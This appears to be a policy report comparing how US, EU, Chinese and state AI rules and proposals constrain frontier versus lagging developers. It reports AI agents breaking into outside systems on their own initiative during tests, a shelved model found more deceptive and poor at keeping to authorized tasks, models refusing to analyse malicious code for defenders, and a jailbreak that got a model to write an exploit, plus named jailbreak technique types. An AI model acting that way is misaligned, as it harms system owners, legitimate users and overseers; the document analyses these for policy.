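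The example also leaves out harm that nobody intends. Suppose that A, while working for its own developer, breaks into two outside systems a month. Blocking every dangerous request to B would not reduce that number, and neither would perfect safeguards against misuse of A, because nobody is misusing it. Only better training, monitoring or containment of A would help, and a rule can require those only if it covers frontier developers.

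### What a rule on the frontier alone can buy

In the example, putting safeguards on A alone reduces successful attacks from 10 per 100 attackers to 4 until B catches up. The number then returns to 10, however good A's safeguards are. If 100 attackers a month are active and B needs six months to catch up, the rule prevents 36 attacks in those six months and none afterward.

The benefit lasts longer if defenders use the six months to repair flaws. Suppose they repair enough to halve the chance that a model as capable as A succeeds, from 10% to 5%. When B catches up, attackers succeed 5 times a month instead of 10. Within eight months, the repairs will have prevented more attacks than the safeguards did. In this example, most of the long-run value of a frontier rule comes from the repairs defenders make during those six months.

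AISI calls this interval "preparation time", and some companies are already trying to use it. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and released it only to trusted organizations. Anthropic's Project Glasswing included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Fortune (2026). In an early result of that kind of access, Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in Firefox. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI delayed a new model in August because of its hacking abilities and gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an existing one.

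Martin reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is encouraging, but it covers only a few months, and it is hard to know whether the patches prevented attacks or attackers were just slow to adopt the new tools.

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whom Martin quotes, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. Safeguards on AI models can also hinder defenders. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall describes how Hugging Face tried to use American models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A frontier rule that slows defenders in this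 way wastes some of the extra time it gives them.

Published security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could build working attacks for about $1,000 each from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Software makers could reduce this risk by keeping fixes private until the update is ready and by getting updates installed faster. Both take planning, and the months before a stronger open-weight model appears are a good time to do it.

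Some critics think it is too late to delay the spread of these capabilities by much. Lawfare argues that open-weight models are already extremely useful for many kinds of attack. It cites an evaluation that found Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 competitive with two frontier models, released only about two months earlier, on structured security tasks, though weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar capabilities.

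Both objections are good reasons not to rely on a frontier rule forever, but a lag of a few months can still be valuable if defenders have early access to the strongest model. Access limits might also lengthen the lag, because some followers train their models on the answers of stronger ones (distillation) and can't copy answers that a safeguard has blocked.

The argument for buying time is strongest for software, where a patch can permanently remove a flaw. It is weaker for biological weapons. Governments could use the time to improve the screening of DNA orders or stockpile protective equipment, but they cannot eliminate people's vulnerability to disease in six months. AISI also cautions against applying its cyber measurements to other capabilities, so the same four to seven months may not be available in biology.

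### Which risks come from which developers

The table assigns the main risks to frontier developers, capability laggards or safeguard laggards, and assesses the evidence for each.

| Risk | Main source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into systems on its own initiative | Frontier developers | Well documented, but only a handful of cases, nearly all in hacking tests with safeguards off |
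| Autonomous attacks on well-defended networks | Frontier developers, until followers catch up | Strong in simulation, weak for networks with active defenders |
| Attacks on poorly defended systems | Any developer with a fairly capable model and weak safeguards | Good evidence of capability, poor evidence of how often attackers use each kind of model |
| Sexual images without consent | Safeguard laggards, including rich ones, and small open-weight models | The harm is well established, but not each developer's share of it |
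| Harm to vulnerable users of chatbots | Companion services and some frontier developers | Mostly allegations in lawsuits |

Lagging developers matter to these risks when their safeguards are weak and the harm takes little skill, or when their models catch up to a level of skill that is already dangerous. Having weaker models does not by itself make them the main source of any of these risks.

The evidence is strongest that the newest frontier models can do things older ones cannot, because AISI could repeat the same test many times. The evidence on who causes the most harm today is much weaker. Better records could change the judgement about harm, particularly if investigators began to report which model an attacker had used. A single open-weight model that solved Zero Energy would change the judgement about frontier models, because anyone who could afford to run it could then attack well-defended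 networks.

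## Whom the AI rules now in force test and constrain

Evaluation rules in the United States and the European Union apply to AI models that are unusually capable or that took an unusual amount of computing power to train. Neither requires every model to reach a minimum score on a safety test before release. China comes closest to such a requirement, though its test mostly concerns what a chatbot may say. The models the US government held back over safety concerns in 2026 belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

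### The American testing scheme

In May 2026, the US Department of Commerce announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump set up a broader scheme by signing an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, officials must develop secret tests of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

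Developers of these models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. It also sets no minimum standard for safeguards. A model with weak hacking skills is not covered, even if users can easily get it to misbehave.

Officials showed companies the detailed framework on 4 August but did not publish it, so outsiders know about it through people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the relevant capabilities are in cybersecurity and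 hacking. His sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX, which owns xAI.

During the 30 days, the models would reportedly be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access, which could reduce the risk from unreleased models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean that a company could not freely use its own new model while the government reviewed it. But officials also asked for models as close to release as possible, and by then a company may have been using them internally for months.

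The secrecy continued in November, when the administration declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework allows developers to share models with foreign governments. That matters for testing because some of the best evidence on frontier models' hacking skills comes from the British government's AISI.

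### Why Anthropic withdrew two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

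The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to prevent the behavior in the report, since an attacker could have used Kimi K2.7 instead. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government has not published its own analysis. Officials may have worried more about what else a bypass might unlock than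 about these vulnerabilities, although no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more of customers' harmless coding requests. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

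Anthropic has some of the best safeguards in the industry, but it fell short of a safeguard standard that nobody had written down. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all frontier developers from releasing new models. That seems right if the standard was that safeguards must have no bypass, since no developer can meet it.

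Anthropic has since begun drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The first of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond what existing tools can do. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the administration's request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Most customers got the model 13 days after the partners, in the general release on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

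OpenAI's tests had not put the model in the company's highest category of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI agreed to the limited release but said such a process should not become the norm, partly because it keeps the best tools from people defending computer systems.

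The request also delayed OpenAI's release of Luna, which costs a fifth as much as Sol per word processed. Of these American interventions, this one came closest to constraining a cheap system, though that system belonged to a leading developer.

Critics on both the left and the right think these requests are voluntary only in name. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later.

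The criticism fits what happened. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because a competitor had just lost its flagship product. The framework is probably about as binding as a law for the companies it covers, though a law would also give them published criteria and a way to appeal.

### The models that the framework leaves out

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework does not apply to open-weight models. According to Axios, the framework states that nothing in it restricts such models once they are released. Chinese developers would have little reason to volunteer in any case. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

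The exemption may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the rules to open-weight models.

Nolan reports that exempt smaller developers face fewer obstacles while they try to catch up, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The review would then work somewhat like eBay's harder badge. Some open-weight developers don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

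The words "state-of-the-art" create another gap. Suppose that in late 2027 a closed model from a smaller company can hack as well as GPT-6.2 Astra can today. If the leading companies have more capable models by then, the smaller company's model might no longer count as state of the art, although it could break into the same networks. A fixed danger threshold would still cover it.

The framework may also miss xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was easy to jailbreak. xAI's agreement with the Commerce Department lets the government test its models, but there is no public sign that a bad result would stop a release.

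### Thresholds in California and New York

Several American states use computing power to decide which developers to regulate. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that California's law, SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that also have at least $500 million in revenue. New York's law originally also required training to cost at least $100 million, and the law covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Illinois has a matching law.

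Only expensive training runs reach the threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. At such prices, New York's cost requirement made little difference, though it would have begun to exempt some models as computing got cheaper. Dropping distilled models from the law's coverage matters more, because distillation is one way a lagging developer can build a capable model cheaply.

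California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize the results when they release a model. They must also report serious incidents to the state. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter disclosure duties. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

These laws don't set a score that a model must meet before release. A developer may release a model that scores alarmingly high on a test of dangerous capabilities, as long as it discloses what the law requires and follows its own framework. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

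The law can still constrain a leading developer by making its voluntary promises legally binding. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation. However, making promises binding gives companies an incentive to promise less.

Toner and Fist see advantages in thresholds based on computing power, because it is fairly easy to define and measure and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. But they warn that developers would look for creative ways to count their computing power, just as companies in other industries adjust their size when they are near a legal threshold.

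The threshold also covers more developers over time. xAI's Grok 3 became the first model above 10²⁶ operations in February 2025. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will be well behind the frontier, though the revenue requirement will still exempt smaller developers from the strictest duties.

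### The European Union after the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also write technical documentation, but providers of free open-source models are largely exempt from that. None of these duties requires a safety test.

Evaluation duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold and would cost about $14 million at the prices above. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk, and change the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

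Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as a misuser would, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act sets no minimum score for a model, but the Commission can demand further safeguards or order a provider to withdraw a model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began only in August 2026, so there is very little record of whom they constrain.

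Even the lower European threshold can miss a capable developer behind the frontier. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training computation is six times the product of these numbers, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer Chinese models probably used more computation. A developer that lags on safeguards can therefore escape evaluation by training efficiently, unless a regulator designates its model for other reasons.

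The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models are separate, so frontier developers did not get the same delay.

The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission announced that the ban began to apply on 2 December. It covers systems however weak or cheap they are, and it addresses a harm that frontier testing can't prevent. But regulators can enforce it without a capability score, so it is more a product ban than an evaluation regime.

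### China's floor for public services

China requires a safety assessment and registration for generative AI services that are open to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion. This covers most chatbots, whatever their capability. Companies that use a model only internally do not need to register it.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 set pass marks for the assessment, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 largely kept them. A developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

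With 1,000 questions, chance has little effect on the result. A model that normally gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would pass the first test about 3% of the time, while one at 92% would pass about 99% of the time. A bigger weakness is that developers write their own question banks, although officials also test the models.

China's minimum requirements have delayed leading companies as well as small ones. Baidu introduced its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the public until the end of August, after the rules took effect. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months.

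China's record shows that a mandatory test can coexist with hundreds of competing services. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Because the regulator lists only registered services, these figures don't show how many others failed, gave up or never applied, or how many developers left the market because of the test.

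Passing also provides little evidence about the safeguards that matter most for weapons or hacking. Many of the questions concern political content, and the James Madison Institute, a free-market American think tank, emphasizes that the process gives the Chinese government a veto over what AI products may output. DeepSeek had to meet these requirements to offer its chatbot in China, yet its R1-0528 model complied with nearly all the malicious requests in CAISI's jailbreak tests. The assessment covers services in China, so it does not protect people elsewhere from someone who downloads and runs a model.

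### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has also held back a flagship model without a government order to do so. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

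This was a safeguard test in the broad sense, and a frontier model failed it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the standard delayed the release by perhaps a month or two.

Under a company standard, the developer can act early and with full access to the model, but it also chooses the pass mark and can lower it when a competitor gets ahead. A less careful developer might never have run the tests, or might have released the model anyway. The decision is good evidence that evaluations can constrain a leader, but weak evidence that voluntary standards will constrain the developers that need them most.

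### What testing and waiting cost

Developers publish little about what evaluations cost them. OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours of computing on automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour, that computing would cost about $1.05 million, excluding staff and outside testers.

The same bill would be 21% of annual revenue for a developer with $5 million in revenue, 0.2% for one at California's $500 million threshold, and about 0.005% for one with $20 billion. If a minimum standard required this much testing from every developer, many small ones would leave the market or never enter it.

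A study that supported the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act estimated that a new quality management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The setup cost would be 4–7% of a year's revenue for a developer with €5 million in revenue, and less than 0.002% for one with €20 billion.

A useful test can be much cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on AISI's hardest simulated network cost roughly $2,000 in total at the median price, although building the network took five months. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 for $58. Finding a failure in a poorly protected model is usually cheap, but showing that a well-protected one has no serious weakness can take a very long search. A regulator could therefore start with a cheap test of every model and reserve the expensive search for well-protected models that are dangerous enough to justify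 it.

For leading developers, delaying a release probably costs far more than testing. Suppose a new model would raise a company's $20 billion annual revenue by 10%. A 13-day delay, like the one for GPT-5.6, would cost about $71 million, and a full 30 days about $164 million. For a company with $5 million in annual revenue and the same 10% gain, 30 days would cost about $41,000. Unlike fixed testing costs, the cost of a delay is roughly proportional to a company's sales.

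### Do the rules mostly constrain weak, cheap systems?

American oversight has mostly targeted frontier developers rather than lagging ones. The government's two known interventions held back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safeguards ranked at or near the top in most comparisons. The August framework leaves out the cheap open-weight models most likely to fail a minimum safety standard. State laws and the EU's evaluation duties also apply mainly to developers that can afford very large training runs.

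The evidence is thin because both interventions happened within a month and under one administration. It is also easier to notice when the government withdraws a famous model than when a small developer abandons a product because of a rule. China is the main exception because its minimum requirements apply to strong and weak services alike, but outsiders cannot see which developers they have driven away.

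The American interventions are hard to classify as targeting either leaders or laggards. The government withdrew Fable 5 because of a weakness in its safeguards, but the weakness worried officials only because the model was so capable. A cheap model with much weaker safeguards could do what the Amazon report described, and it stayed available. In practice, the United States has applied a very strict safeguard standard at the frontier and almost none below it.

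| Regime | Who it covers | What it tests | What can follow | Whom it has visibly bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order and August framework | Closed models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities; open-weight models exempt | Dangerous cyber capabilities, with secret benchmarks | Up to 30 days of government review, formally voluntary | OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 for 13 days while officials were still writing the framework |
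| US export controls of June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No published test; officials acted on a reported bypass | Loss of access until the government is satisfied | Anthropic, for 19 days |
| California's SB 53, with similar laws in Illinois and, from 2027, New York | Models above 10²⁶ operations; strictest duties at $500 million in revenue | The developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk | Disclosure, and fines for breaking the law or the developer's own framework | Large developers, through disclosure; one disputed accusation against OpenAI |
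| EU duties for all general-purpose models | Nearly all providers, with exemptions for open-source models | No safety test | Fines for missing documents or policies | Little record yet |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Models above 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer rebuts the presumption, and others the Commission designates | Capabilities and safeguards, including under attack | Required safeguards, withdrawal or fines | Little record, since enforcement began in August 2026 |
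| China's assessment and registration | Generative AI services open to the Chinese public | Mostly the content of answers, with fixed pass marks | No public launch until the service passes | Baidu and at least one smaller developer, through delays; exits unknown |
| OpenAI's own release standard | OpenAI's models | Whether the model behaves as intended | The company delays or shelves the model | OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

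## Proposals for whom to target, and who makes them

Current American and European rules focus on the most capable models. Some proposals would make those rules much stricter. Others would set a minimum standard for safeguards, regulate whole companies instead of individual models, or require almost no official testing before release. Several of the best-known proposals come from the companies they would regulate, so critics have questioned those companies' motives.

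### Stricter rules for the frontier

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for targeting the frontier. They argued that a new model may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted. Once many people use it, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse, and the same abilities may soon spread to models without effective safeguards. Governments therefore have the best chance of preventing harm before the first such model comes out. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers assess each model's risks, let outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether and how widely to release it.

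In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed going further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally.
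- Government agencies, or testers they license, would check frontier models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days.
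- The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei had earlier considered capping the computing power that companies use for research. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) reports that Amodei now prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, because this rewards companies for making their models safer.

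The plan suits the risks that frontier developers create before they release anything, such as the break-ins during tests.

However, a rule that covers only frontier developers leaves other developers' safeguards unchanged. Amodei argues that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk. He is writing about frontier companies, but the same is true of a lagging developer once its model is good enough to help an attacker. His answer is for the United States to keep Chinese followers behind by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, protecting model weights from theft and cracking down on distillation.

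The waiting period could work against this. If it delays the next frontier model by 90 days while followers continue at their old pace, a six-month lead shrinks to three months, and defenders have half as long to repair flaws before an open-weight model can exploit them. The lead would shrink less if followers depend on copying the leaders' answers, since the delay would slow them too.

Anderljung and colleagues reply more simply that frontier regulation should be only one part of AI policy. This is reasonable, but someone still has to write the rules for developers behind the frontier.

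### A floor based on what competitors already do

Amodei hopes competition will spread good safety practices in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. If he is right, safeguards that customers don't pay for can still benefit a developer by helping it hire scarce researchers, though the evidence is mostly his own account.

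This process can be slow. Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, whereas open-weight models have recently taken about four to eight months to match frontier capabilities. One framework is limited evidence, but if protections usually spread more slowly than capabilities, some developers will have dangerous models well before competition leads them to add safeguards. This is the argument for combining the race with a legal minimum, and Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

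FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is a detailed proposal for such a floor. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists 67 techniques for getting past safeguards, such as role-play, false claims of authority and requests written in code, which combine to make more than 100 million possible attacks. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of this kind reliably gets it to help with cyberattacks or weapons that could cause mass casualties.

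The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so passing does not prove that a model is secure. Failing is more informative because it means the developer has not matched publicly described defences that several competitors already use. A developer can't easily argue that such a standard is impossible to meet, which is an advantage over the unwritten standard Anthropic faced in June, when officials acted on a single bypass.

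FAR.AI wrote the standard for frontier models, but a government could extend it to any model capable enough to give an attacker serious help.

### What happens when the floor moves

FAR.AI plans to update the standard as attacks and defences improve. Suppose a regulator did this by requiring whatever level of protection at least two developers had already reached. The table shows how this minimum might change with four developers, A to D. The numbers are the hours an expert would need to break each one's safeguards.

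| Stage | A | B | C | D | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 40 | 30 | 5 | 1 | None |
| The rule takes effect | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A improves | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B matches A | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The regulator updates the floor | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Unless a second developer follows A, the floor stays at 30 hours, even if attackers improve and 30 hours is no longer enough. Developers might also hold back to avoid a stricter requirement, much as a leader can, in theory, commit early to a quality that causes the government to choose a weaker standard. A regulator therefore needs some independent judgement of how much protection the risk requires.

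Whether A gains from improving depends on why it wanted better safeguards. Suppose the improvement costs $20 million, and being visibly safer than its rivals brings in $15 million a year until they catch up. If they take three years, A makes a profit of $25 million. If the floor forces them to catch up after one year, A loses $5 million. A floor that moves quickly can therefore discourage safety research, just as a very short patent can discourage invention.

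But A also gains if the new requirement raises its rivals' costs. If C had to withdraw its model and A won business worth more than $5 million from C's customers, the improvement would be profitable. A moving floor could then encourage the leader to invest in safety by letting it raise rivals' costs, which is also why critics distrust leaders who support floors. A regulator could give developers more time to profit from an improvement by updating the floor less often, but this would leave known weaknesses in place for longer.

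Open-weight models are the biggest problem for any such floor, because users can remove the safeguards after a model passes. A floor would still improve the hosted versions of these models, which people without the skill or equipment to do this are more likely to use. If the regulator also required safeguards to survive modification, and no developer could manage this, the floor would amount to a ban on releasing the weights of highly capable models. Supporters of a universal floor need to decide whether they would accept that ban, which would not bind developers in countries that did not adopt it.

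### Rules for companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating the companies that build frontier models. Its sample legal wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year. The duties could range from publishing test results to undergoing inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants.

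They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug's risks change little after it leaves the factory, but a bank's risks depend on how it manages its whole business, and a failure in one part can make a previously safe product dangerous. Similarly, an AI company might let a spy steal a valuable training method, or use one flawed model to train others, and a rule about the properties of each released model would miss both problems.

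A spending threshold also avoids some difficult definitions. Under a threshold based on training computation, regulators must decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data, and when an updated model counts as a new one. A computation threshold can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. A rule that took effect when a developer found a dangerous capability would give developers a reason not to look for one.

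Small developers would benefit most from this approach, since they would have no new duties. It would cover a large company's cheap models as well as its flagship, which makes sense given how badly one of Google's cheaper models did on Gray Swan's cheating test. It would also cover a well-funded start-up with no products, although such a company would escape the strictest duties in California's law, which depend partly on revenue.

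The threshold would miss companies that catch up cheaply. At the computing prices used earlier for California's threshold, training DeepSeek's V3 would have cost about $5 million, or 0.5% of the $1 billion trigger. DeepSeek's total research spending must have been much higher, but a follower could still get far without reaching the threshold. A company could also try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle this, since banking and labour law already provide ways to treat related companies as one, and few companies are large enough to need watching.

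They give more weight to the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to models far behind the frontier. They believe special rules for the largest developers would still be necessary if that happened, because the newest systems would pose their own risks. They admit they have no very good answer for the other models. Restrictions on possessing powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about making infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence.

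Since July 2025, open-weight models have stayed close behind the frontier in hacking. Rules that target companies now look more useful for supervising how leading developers build and use their models than for controlling who gets a given capability.

### Company incentives and lawsuits

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes official vetting altogether. He argues that developers cannot predict all their own models' failures, so a government certificate would create a false sense of security. He also argues that established companies could afford the approval process more easily than start-ups, and that shared requirements would make AI products more alike.

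Lyons would rely on reputation, commercial incentives and lawsuits. His main example is Anthropic's decision, made without a government order, to give Claude Mythos only to selected defenders. Courts would deal with the harms that companies failed to prevent, and industry standards would develop from those cases.

Rogers found that fear of lawsuits probably made some deregulated medical devices safer, which gives this argument some support. AI developers could face similar pressure when they harm identifiable victims. If a model gets into a company's database, the company can often show what happened, and OpenAI or Anthropic could afford to pay damages.

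But Mythos is only one example, from a careful company. xAI faced the same courts and could have copied the same public defences, yet it released Grok 4.5 with weak safeguards. Relying on liability would also constrain the richest developers more than laggards that have few assets or whose open-weight models are hard to trace.

Lyons is right that a test cannot certify a model as safe, but it can reveal a serious danger, and a regulator can act on that danger without claiming to have found all the others. Liability and testing can also work together. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks complying with safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

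### The charge that leaders want to hurt cheaper rivals

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules for its own benefit. VandeHei and Allen quote him explaining that the costs are fixed and that "big labs can absorb" them, but the developers of the many small custom models that businesses use could not.

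The arithmetic is sound, as OpenAI's testing bill for GPT-5.6 illustrates. But Amodei's plan, as Stanton reports it, covers frontier models, and most small custom models aren't frontier models. Sacks's objection is stronger against a minimum standard that required expensive testing of every model. It would also apply to Amodei's plan if the law defined "frontier" loosely, for example by including any model a business had adapted from a frontier one.

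Others have also questioned the companies' motives. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic cannot afford to lose an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

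Amodei's proposals on China would hurt cheap rivals more clearly than the rest of his plan. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation would make it harder for Chinese developers to offer nearly the same capabilities for less. They could also give defenders more time. The commercial benefit and the safety benefit come from the same delay, so evidence of one does not disprove the other.

### The leaked bill

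In October 2026, Anthropic faced almost the opposite criticism after Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was too easy on frontier developers, including Anthropic. Under the bill, outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer. The bill would also have overridden state laws such as California's SB 53.

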